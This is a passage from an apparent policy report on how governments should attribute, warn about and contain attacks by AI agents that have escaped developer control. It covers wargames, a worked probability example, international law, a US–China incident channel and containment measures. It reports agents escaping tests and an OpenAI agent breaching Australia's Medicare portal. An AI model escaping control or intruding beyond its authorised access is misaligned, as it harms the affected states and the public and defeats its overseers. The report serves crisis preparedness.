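In every run, the players argued about who was to blame, especially whether China was involved. If China had done it, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If uncontrolled agents had done it, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading.

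The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. To work together against an agent, each country would have to tell the other which of its networks were compromised. Both would be unlikely to do so while Washington expected to fight China and was sending warships towards its coast.

The conflict between moving forces and explaining the move may be slightly exaggerated, since a government can do both at once, as President Johnson did over the *Liberty* in 1967. But Johnson only had to say where some planes were going, which is much easier than sharing a list of his own country's weaknesses.

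Smith and colleagues also report that uncertainty about further attacks would push players towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action caused disruption. This is worrying because an uncontrolled agent is likely to keep intruding. Each new intrusion would look like part of a campaign, so B's leaders could become more willing to retaliate even if they had learned nothing new about who was responsible.

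### Steps that make sense whatever the cause

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would choose no matter who had attacked. They named the first three in the table. They asked for separate communications and backups after learning that agents were responsible, but both would also help against human attackers. The last step and most of the drawbacks are inferred.

| Step | Source | Main drawback |
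|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command networks | Players | Much of the work takes too long to start in a crisis |
| Isolate data centres that may be compromised | Players | Innocent customers lose their services |
| Prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | Players | Needs help from manufacturers, some of them abroad |
| Switch to communications the intruder can't reach | Players in one run | The equipment has to exist beforehand |
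| Restore essential services from backups | Players | The intruder may get in again |
| Copy logs and affected machines before wiping them | Inferred | Repairs take longer |

Players found it easier to agree on these steps than to work out how to take them. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, because an intruder might disable a software switch.

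Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The players didn't reach agreement in either run. If a government hasn't decided what to tell the public before a crisis, some citizens will probably decide for themselves whether to destroy machines.

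"Cause-neutral" is a more accurate name than "no-regret" for some of these measures. Officials can take them without knowing who attacked, but the measures can still do harm. Disconnecting a data centre could stop a hospital's booking system, and the players worried about the economic and social effects of an emergency shutdown. Such a step can also alarm a rival that sees a state's military networks suddenly go quiet.

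### What the exercise leaves out

RAND's researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control when they wrote the scenario, so the second turn is not evidence that an unexplained cyberattack is likely to come from an uncontrolled agent. The turn also gave the players a confirmed answer after one week, which real officials may never get.

In this light role-play, players represented their departments' interests but could depart from them, and their choices put no real careers or cities at risk. The researchers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. They drew their findings from notetakers' records of the discussions and don't report how many players favoured each response. Richard Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what these four sessions can support.

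All the roles were American, so nobody was playing China and could turn down the players' offers to cooperate with it. It is hard to say how Beijing would react to a real offer. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, based on Reuters reporting, reports that a Chinese AI safety framework has included a loss-of-control scenario since September 2024, so Chinese officials would at least recognise the problem. But China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and an official who agreed with him might well mistake an escaped American agent for a weapon.

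The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 that did include players in the role of China. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that the players began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. The scenario then gave them reasons to suspect a rival, adding signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. RAND's players were likely to go through this in the opposite order, suspecting a rival first and learning about the agents later.

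The order may have affected their decisions, because people often stick to the first explanation they hear, but IST published no detailed results and didn't say how many people took part. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations they had faced. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a later IST paper (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), reports that two exercises involving loss of control revealed a real gap in knowledge about its consequences, particularly among policymakers.

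*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that dealt with a related problem. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The players had less reason to wonder who was responsible, but they still lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also depended on what the model's developer chose to tell them. In the scenario, their own government had funded and publicly backed that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. State A's ministers could face the same embarrassment just when B most needs an honest answer from them.

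### A worked example

Suppose state B has suffered an attack like the one in RAND's exercise and suspects its rival, state A. B's analysts consider only three explanations. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that A's government ordered the attack, a 10 per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI agent did it, and a 30 per cent chance that criminals did. All the numbers in this example are invented.

B then learns that A's own networks have been hit too, and that the intruder keeps adapting to B's defences but has made no demands. The analysts estimate how likely each discovery would be under each explanation. For example, a government would rarely damage its own networks, and criminals usually ask for money.

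| | A ordered it | Uncontrolled agent | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood that A is hit too | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood of adaptive activity without demands | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| Probability after both discoveries | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

The analysts get the last row by dividing each product by the total of all three, 0.086. The uncontrolled agent goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely. After the first discovery alone, criminals would have been the leading suspects, at 48 per cent.

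B's leaders also have to consider how much they would lose from each response if they were wrong about the cause. They can mobilise against A, cooperate with A, or harden and isolate their own systems. The first three columns of numbers show B's loss from each response under each explanation. The other columns show the expected loss, which is the average of those losses weighted by the probabilities of the explanations.

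| Response | A ordered it | Uncontrolled agent | Criminals | Expected loss at first | After both discoveries | If A could fake the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | 20 | 90 | 60 | 39.0 | 71.2 | 37.7 |
| Cooperate | 90 | 20 | 20 | 62.0 | 34.7 | 70.8 |
| Harden and isolate | 40 | 45 | 30 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 40.7 |

Hardening is best at first, though only slightly better than mobilising. It would never be the best choice if B knew the cause. It is best under uncertainty because it is never disastrous, while each of the other responses could result in a loss of 90 for B. After the two discoveries, cooperation is best.

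The result changes if A could have planned the attack to look like an accident. A might damage a few of its own unimportant networks and tell its hackers not to make demands. Suppose this raises the likelihoods of the two signs under a state attack to 0.5 and 0.6. The probability that A ordered the attack then rises to about 73 per cent, and mobilising becomes B's best option. The same evidence that pointed to an accident now makes B more suspicious of A than it was at the start, because it makes criminals a much less likely cause.

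B's leaders should therefore estimate how often a state attack would produce both signs. The figure was 3 per cent in the original example and is 30 per cent with the faking. If the other numbers stay the same, cooperation is best below about 5 per cent, hardening is best from there to 24 per cent, and mobilising is best above that. A government that has no idea how good its rival is at deception has a strong reason to stay with hardening.

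The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent for any given cause. For example, if an uncontrolled agent was responsible, learning that A was hit should not change B's estimate of how likely the intruder is to adapt or make demands. This assumption may be false, because both reports might come from the same security company's reading of the same logs, and a single mistake could then produce both. If the second report added nothing, the probabilities would stay at 24, 28 and 48 per cent, and hardening and cooperation would be practically tied. Officials should find out where each report came from before counting them as separate evidence.

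### Whether waiting helps an attacker

Delay is dangerous if A really did attack. A could use the time to strike again or to move forces while B's ministers debate the logs. It might fake an accident to gain that time. Another country could also take advantage of the confusion, and the players in the Robot Insurgency exercise asked for ways to deter governments from doing so.

A different set of RAND games shows what the mistake could look like. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven sessions, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China really was responsible. China exploited Americans' anger about AI with a disinformation campaign and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was behind the events and how to respond in time for a response to be useful. Officials who practised only one of these scenarios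 might become too ready to assume its cause, which is an accident in the Robot Insurgency and China in this one.

In the worked example, B's leaders could always pick a response with a loss of 20 if they knew the cause for certain. That would reduce their expected loss from 37.5 to 20, so they should accept up to 17.5 of extra loss from waiting to find out. Real evidence is worth less, because if B can only check whether the two signs are present and then choose the best response to what it finds, its expected loss falls only to about 32.8. The checks are therefore worth about 4.7. If each day of waiting adds 1 to B's expected loss, B should wait for the checks only if they will take less than about 4.7 days.

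This limits how long planners can wait, but the limit will differ between responses. A government can punish an attacker months later, as the United States did with its sanctions over NotPetya. But if A might be about to invade an island, B's ships may have to leave port this week. B's leaders should find out which of their options will expire and how soon, since they lose little by delaying the others.

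They can also prepare to respond faster later without committing themselves to a response. Recalling crews and fuelling ships in their home ports saves time if war comes and is easy to undo if it doesn't. Moving the ships towards A is harder to undo. A may notice even the preparations at home, so B would need to consider how they look from outside.

The objection about delay is strongest when the intruder is in a nuclear warning system, because B has no time to investigate. Most of the useful work for that case, such as building independent sensors, has to happen years earlier.

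### When a state is responsible for a company's agent

Knowing where an agent came from doesn't establish that a government is responsible for it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution identifies an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a government's public statement about who is to blame. Legal attribution is the determination of whether an act counts as an act of the state.

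The difference affects what B may lawfully do. A government may take countermeasures to make another state stop a wrongful act. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as entering another state's servers. They are lawful only if the wrongful act is legally attributable to the target state, so B's public accusation isn't enough. If B acts on a mistaken attribution, it may itself have broken the law.

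In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, a state under attack asks the state it suspects for help and gets none. It enters that state's networks without permission and only then discovers that military personnel took part in some of the attacks. Its suspicion happened to be at least partly right. If the victim had instead found a company that had lost control of an AI agent, it would have had much more trouble justifying the intrusion.

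A private company's conduct usually counts as a state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Brazil endorsed this rule for cyber operations in 2021, in a statement that CCDCOE reproduces. International lawyers use "effective control" here to mean the state's control over the people who acted, not anyone's ability to stop a machine. A company testing an agent for its own purposes doesn't meet the condition merely because it is based in state A.

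According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a nonpublic Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government. Under the ordinary rule, that intrusion wasn't an act of the United States unless American officials had directed or controlled it. Australia, an American ally, would probably have accepted this quickly. A rival might have reached the same legal conclusion and still suspected that American intelligence was involved.

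A government that runs the agent itself may find it harder to avoid responsibility, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their authority. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. By analogy, A's government might not escape responsibility by saying that its military agent had ignored instructions. The law is unsettled, however, because these rules assume that a human acted, and the use of an AI system can make it unclear who did, or whether anyone did.

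A's government could also become responsible by trying to help. Chen and colleagues suggest that a team of officials and private security experts might count as a state organ if the government kept full authority over it during a cyber emergency. If such a team pursued a company's escaped agent into B's networks, A could be responsible for the pursuit even if it was not responsible for the escape.

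Even when an attack isn't legally A's own, A may have failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. In ITPro's *Counting the consequences of cyber attacks*, Antonio Coco, one of the report's contributors, says that if hackers in Italy attack another country without Italian support, Italy may still be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, and countermeasures could be lawful. Schmid and Erceiş write that international law requires states to take measures against harm from private actors, including cyber harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* calls the duty of care over AI agents only arguable, and adds that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. That defence became weaker in 2026, because so many agents had escaped from tests that a government could hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable.

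The plea of necessity is another possible justification for urgent action under international law, and it doesn't depend on who is to blame. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, provided it doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. B might use this plea to justify disabling a server in A that was attacking B's hospitals. The conditions are strict, so a minister shouldn't count on meeting them.

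The company can be liable even if no state is. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, that prevents developers and users of an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that others share the blame. A lawsuit would take far too long to help in a crisis, but B's leaders have one less reason to retaliate against A if they know that somebody will probably have to pay damages.

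### A procedure for the first days

B's officials need a procedure that doesn't force them to choose a culprit on the first morning. It has five parts.

1. Treat technical origin and responsibility as separate findings.
2. Attach a level of confidence to each finding.
3. Take cause-neutral steps at once.
4. Put off steps that would be hard to reverse, unless waiting would clearly cost more.
5. Set a time to review the decision.

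The first two parts could take the form of a one-page assessment like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Who could improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carried out the attack? | An AI agent | 95% | B's investigators |
| Where did it run? | On servers rented by a company in A | 70% | The companies that own the servers |
| Did A's government order it? | Probably not | 79% | A's government and the company |
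| Is A legally responsible? | Not yet known | – | B's lawyers, once they have the other answers |

Separate answers make it less likely that confidence in one finding will carry over to the next. Governments and criminals can use AI agents too, so investigators can be nearly certain that an agent carried out the attack and still know little about who, if anyone, sent it, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. The third answer also needs a percentage, because one minister may take "probably not" to mean 55 per cent and another may take it to mean 95 per cent.

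The assessment should also show whom to ask. CEPA, an American policy institute, observes that a company hosting an agent may have direct technical control that governments lack. If B considers only A's government, it may overlook the people who can switch the agent off.

Steps that are hard to reverse include attacking A, sending forces towards it and publicly naming it as the culprit. A leader who accuses A on television will find it difficult to withdraw the accusation, and A's government may feel it has to respond. B can instead say, truthfully, that the attack passed through servers in A and that the investigation continues. Wiping the affected machines is also irreversible, since it destroys evidence that could later clear A or prove its guilt.

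The faster the damage is growing, the sooner the review should take place. It might come after a few hours for a power grid and after a couple of days for a port with stopped cranes. The reviewers should include somebody who didn't make the original assessment, because those who did will be inclined to defend it. They should ask what each explanation would have led them to expect since the last meeting. For example, if A had launched the attack to cover an invasion, B would expect to see ships and troops moving by now.

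B's leaders also need to decide in advance what happens if the review finds nothing new. They could keep the protective measures, drop any that do more harm than good, and set a time for another review. A is no more likely to be guilty because a deadline has passed, so B shouldn't mobilise merely because its investigators are slow.

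## When and how to warn another government

Investigators in state B may trace an AI agent to servers in state A without learning whether anyone there sent it, and they will have to guess if A's officials say nothing. Before A's officials can help, they have to decide whom to tell, how sure they need to be and how much to reveal.

### The Australian Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

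Those 84 days consist of two delays. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and Australia learned of it 10 to 40 days later. A hotline could have shortened only the second delay, so even an immediate call would have come at least 44 days after the breach. The breach happened before the Hugging Face attack but was discovered after it, so a company that discovers one escape should search its older records for others.

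If the portal had belonged to China instead of an American ally, Beijing would have had several reasons for suspicion. Health records are useful to spies because they can reveal an official's secret illness or where a soldier's family lives. Twelve weeks is long enough to copy the data and remove the evidence. OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July without mentioning the portal. The notice would also have arrived 13 days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began.

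There are innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI couldn't have mentioned the portal in July because it didn't yet know about the breach. But a Chinese analyst who already suspected American intelligence would have found that explanation too convenient, and might have assumed the notice came only because the story was about to leak. American officials who found a Chinese company's AI agent in Medicare records would probably reason the same way.

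The likely result would have been a public accusation and perhaps a cancelled visit, not a war. Even a cancelled visit would have done harm, because the two governments agreed on their incident channel during that visit.

### Who has to know first

The first call should go from the company in A to its own government. A minister who first hears about the agent from B can only deny it or stall. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, an American government broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would both first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies are asked but not required to make such reports under the American practices published in October 2026.

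The report should go to one desk staffed at all hours. The staff there must then tell A's armed forces, who might otherwise see B raise its alert level and not know why. The staff must also ask A's intelligence services whether the operation is theirs. The question is awkward, but without an answer A's diplomats might assure B that nobody ordered the intrusion and then find out that a secret unit did. If the services won't answer, the message to B should leave out that assurance.

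Contact lists should name offices instead of people. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions that growing technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. A foreign duty officer who had only the old director's number would have had trouble reaching the new one.

It is less clear whether the company should also warn the victim directly. Engineers can exchange network addresses while ministries are still drafting messages, which could spare a hospital several hours of disruption. But the company may contradict its own government or reveal secret information. A reasonable compromise is for the company to tell its government first, then send the victim the technical details after two hours unless the government objects. If the agent may be inside a strategic system, the government should give the warning itself, immediately.

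When an AI agent has reached several countries, officials should first warn the government most likely to mistake it for an attack, especially if that government would have little time to decide how to respond. Officials will want to start with their allies, but an ally will forgive an hour's delay.

### What should trigger a call

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

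Under Triolo's trigger, a breach in China like the Medicare one would require a call as soon as anyone discovered it, but under Chan's it might never require one. Chan's trigger also would not require a call about an agent that got into a missile-warning network but did no damage. Triolo's, however, would cover even an agent that guessed the password to a hobby forum. Frequent calls would give staff useful practice, though they might also lead staff to ignore them.

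On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a trigger closer to Chan's. *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes a mechanism for major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. An engineer at a company can't judge whether an incident has reached that level, so the company's duty to report needs a simpler test.

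A sensible approach would use both triggers and send the calls to different people. Melanie Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. The table combines these ideas with the alert levels proposed earlier, and its deadlines are only suggestions.

| What A suspects | Who calls whom | Deadline |
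|---|---|---|
| An agent is loose, with no sign that it has gone abroad (level 2) | Nobody yet, but A drafts the message | – |
| It may have entered systems in B, with no serious harm known (level 3) | Technical desk to technical desk | 24 hours |
| It may have disrupted a hospital, port, bank or power supply in B (level 3) | Technical desks and foreign ministries | 2 hours |
| It may be in a strategic system, or B has changed its alert status (level 4) | Leaders, military commanders and technical desks, all at once | Immediately |

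A should warn B when it thinks the agent may have reached B, without waiting for proof. This follows from the earlier formula for acting on an uncertain alarm. Suppose a mistaken technical notice does A 1 unit of harm and failing to send a needed one does 50. A should send the notice if it thinks there is at least a 2 per cent chance that the agent has reached B. A mistaken call between leaders might do 10 units of harm and missing a real emergency 1,000, so a chance of about 1 per cent is enough to justify the call. These figures are invented and leave out the effect of repeated mistakes. A tenth mistaken warning would probably do far more harm than the first, because B would have stopped listening.

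State B may know about the agent before state A does, as Hugging Face did. The channel therefore needs a standard form for questions as well as one for warnings, so that B can ask whether anyone in A has lost control of an agent without accusing A of anything.

### What the first message should say

A government could use a hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In the first hours, "still under investigation" will nearly always be the honest choice, because the government won't yet have much of the evidence it needs to call the operation an accident.

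A first message might read like this:

> This is notice 1, sent at 14:20 GMT on 3 March. A company in our country has lost track of an AI agent it was testing. The agent may have entered the crane-scheduling system at your northern port at about 09:00 GMT today. We don't know whether it has reached other systems or whether copies are still running. We have found no sign that any part of our government ordered this, but we are still checking. The company has cancelled the passwords it knows the agent was using. We attach network addresses and file fingerprints that should help you find it. Our armed forces have not changed their alert status. Please confirm that you have received this message, and tell us if you see the agent anywhere else. We will write again by 18:20 GMT, even if we have learned nothing new.

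"We have found no sign" is weaker than "we didn't do it", but A can stand by it if the investigation later turns up something embarrassing. Giving a time for the next message keeps B from reading anything into four hours of silence. The sentence about the armed forces belongs in the message only if it is true.

The message also avoids calling the event an "SI incident". Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but a foreign duty officer who reads that a super intelligence has escaped might imagine something much worse than a software agent in a port computer.

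Some evidence, such as network addresses, times, stolen accounts and file fingerprints, helps B find the agent. A should send this with the first message, since it reveals little about the model. The evidence that would help support A's explanation is more sensitive. It includes the agent's instructions, the orders to stop it and the company's internal discussions, and A may need days to decide what it can share.

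If state A plans to show state B its logs later, it can make them more convincing by sending a cryptographic hash of them with its first warning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. When A opens the logs a week later, B can use the hash to check that nobody has altered them since the warning. The hash can't show that the logs were genuine to begin with, but a forger would have much less time, because they would have to finish before A sent the hash.

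Each later message should have a number, repeat the earlier claims and mark each one as confirmed, changed or withdrawn. If A learns an hour after its first message that the agent has reached a second port, it should tell B at once rather than wait for the 18:20 update, because B will trust A less if B's own investigators find the second port first. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original claim, including B's military. When A believes it has stopped every copy, it should explain how it checked and ask B to look for new activity before either side closes the case.

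### The state of the US–China channel

Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results of Xi's visit. It said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's State Council published a nearly identical text the next day with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

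In both texts, the dialogue already exists, but the two governments still have to set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The US–China AI dialogue was meant to cover loss of control from the start. Bessent said in September that he wanted protocols covering runaway agents and non-state actors, Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. But Bessent and He lead the dialogue as their countries' trade negotiators, and they held its first session during economic talks on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but neither is in charge of missile warning. The two governments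 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists this as a separate item. Unless somebody connects the AI dialogue to those military communications, a warning could reach the Treasury hours before it reaches the officers watching the radar.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would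 happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details.

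The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). It is unconfirmed whether the session took place or whether the channel now works. Planners should not rely on the channel until someone has sent a test message through it and received a reply. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a good occasion to announce the duty desks and their contact details.

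### Two promises about human control

Two understandings between the US and Chinese presidents are easy to confuse. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second understanding, from Shenzhen, is much wider. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

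The newer understanding covers more but is vaguer. An officer who clicks to approve whatever the machine suggests could count as "involved". Bessent referred to "any" military decisions and "major" military actions in the same sentence, so the governments would have to decide which operations count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Xi's remarks in the Global Times report are more general than Bessent's description.

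Neither promise covers an agent that escapes from a company, because no government made a military decision. The promises may also discourage warnings about military systems. If A has promised that humans will always be involved, telling B that an armed drone acted on its own means admitting that A broke its promise.

Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang made more specific proposals in September 2026. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Jiang wanted clear red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline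 for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two sides couldn't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

A list of protected systems would be particularly useful for warnings, since it could also show where any sign of an AI agent requires an immediate call. Jiang's hotline would also reach military officers, whom a channel run by trade negotiators may not reach.

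The red lines might help B interpret an uncontrolled agent's actions, though they wouldn't stop the agent. If A has a long record of leaving hospitals alone, an intrusion into a hospital is more likely to be an accident. But the same intrusion would look like proof of bad faith to B if it already thinks A never meant to keep its promise. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them.

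### Reasons to stay silent

A warning can reveal secrets. If the agent got into B's port through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, telling B about the flaw lets B repair its own systems but also attack A's. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A can reduce the risk by immediately telling B which machines to isolate, then describing the flaw only after A has fixed its own systems. B's port stays exposed to other intruders in the meantime, so the delay should be days at most.

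Liability gives companies a reason to delay reporting an escape. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management, not on its agents. That puts responsibility on people who can change how the tests run, but it may also make executives want lawyers to review everything first. If a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught hiding an escape, the penalty for hiding it must be more than ten times what reporting would cost in fines and lost business before reporting becomes cheaper. Regulators should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the escape itself. Governments could similarly encourage each other to give warnings by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility.

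A's leaders may also fear looking weak, especially before a summit. The Soviet government had that fear after the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. It said nothing publicly for two days, and acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. An AI agent leaves evidence on its victims' computers, so A can't count on keeping the incident secret either. Regular test messages and notices about small incidents would make it less humiliating to send a warning about a serious incident.

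### Reasons to doubt a warning

B may suspect that A is warning it only to delay its response. Officials on both sides have also said things in public that make an honest warning harder to believe. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If Beijing called to say that a Chinese company had lost control of an agent, many American officials would assume the incident was another attack.

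A warning is more credible if it arrives before the other government has noticed the intrusion. Suppose AI agents from state A intrude on state B's systems 100 times, and that 50 of these intrusions are accidents and 50 are attacks. A reports 30 of the accidents before B notices them and the other 20 afterwards. Attackers rarely reveal an intruder that B hasn't found, so suppose A falsely reports only one attack as an accident before B notices it, and 20 afterwards. About 97 per cent of the early warnings are then true, compared with 50 per cent of the late ones. An attacker who understood this could report a trivial intrusion early to hide a serious one, so B should keep looking after it finds the agent that A described.

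B can use much of the message without believing the rest of it. Blocking the network addresses A sent makes sense whoever is behind them, but B's engineers should first check that the block won't cut off something they need. They should also open the attachments on an isolated computer.

If state A tells state B that the agent's activity will end at 15:00 and it does, B learns that A has some power over the agent. B would see the same thing if A had been running the agent all along, so stopping it on request offers limited reassurance. The agent's logs are better evidence, particularly if A sent B a hash of them before it knew what B would ask.

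B may not answer, as China didn't during the 2023 balloon crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, thinks Chinese officials might need days to agree on a response. A should therefore send a written message that B can use without a conversation, both through the channel and through A's embassy. The two governments could also give their duty desks standing permission to confirm receipt and pass technical details to engineers, since neither action commits a government to a view of who is to blame.

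### Reservations in Washington and Beijing

Reporters asked China's foreign ministry on 28 September whether the new arrangement was closer to American thinking than to China's. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*.

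China also argues that AI safety shouldn't become a pretext for technological barriers. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A Chinese official who had to report losing control of a model might reasonably wonder whether Washington would use the report to justify the next restriction. Washington could promise not to, but the promise would be hard to check.

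Trump said after the September summit that he didn't want to merge American AI development with China's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. A duty to warn fits within those limits better than most agreements would, because neither country has to slow its AI development or share its models.

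### Governments without a channel

The channel would not have helped Australia, because it covers only the United States and China. It would not help India if a Chinese AI agent got into its power grid, or Russia if an American one got into its satellites. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met during Trump's trip, but KJZZ reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

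Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a better arrangement for radiation. Under this convention, a state where a nuclear accident happens must promptly notify, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that may be affected. A similar rule for AI would require a government to warn every country whose systems a lost agent may have entered. This would be harder to carry out, because nobody can predict with much confidence where an agent will go next, whereas forecasters can predict where the wind will take radioactive dust. AI also has no equivalent of the agency, with its round-the-clock staff and list of national contacts.

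China might be easier to persuade than the United States because it prefers to work through the United Nations. In the meantime, smaller countries should make sure that the large AI developers and those developers' governments have a working phone number for each country's national cyber response team, and that the line is staffed at weekends.

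## How to contain the system without seeming to attack

Stopping an uncontrolled agent often means taking steps that an attacker would also take. A government that cuts its own networks off from the world may appear to be preparing for war, and one that disables servers abroad is hacking another country, whatever its reason. Some emergency measures also cut the connections a government would use to explain itself.

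### Five measures, from the narrowest to the widest

The entries in this table are inferred, because no government has publicly acknowledged taking the wider measures against an AI agent.

| Measure | Who can order it | What other states see | Likely misreading | Notice or consent that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a service | The developer, or a regulator with emergency powers | Their banks or hospitals lose an AI model | A sanction | Give the reason publicly and cut off every country's customers alike |
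| Isolating a data centre | The owner, or the host government if it has emergency powers | Traffic stops and guards may appear | Hiding evidence or a military project | Tell foreign customers and promise to keep the logs |
| Cutting network links | Telecoms companies and the governments that regulate them | Routes vanish, perhaps including military ones | Preparation for war | Say which links and for how long, and ask the countries that rely on them |
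| Acting on computers in another country | The host government, or another state with its consent or under a narrow legal exception | A foreign state's hackers in their systems | Sabotage or spying | Written consent listing the machines, actions and times |
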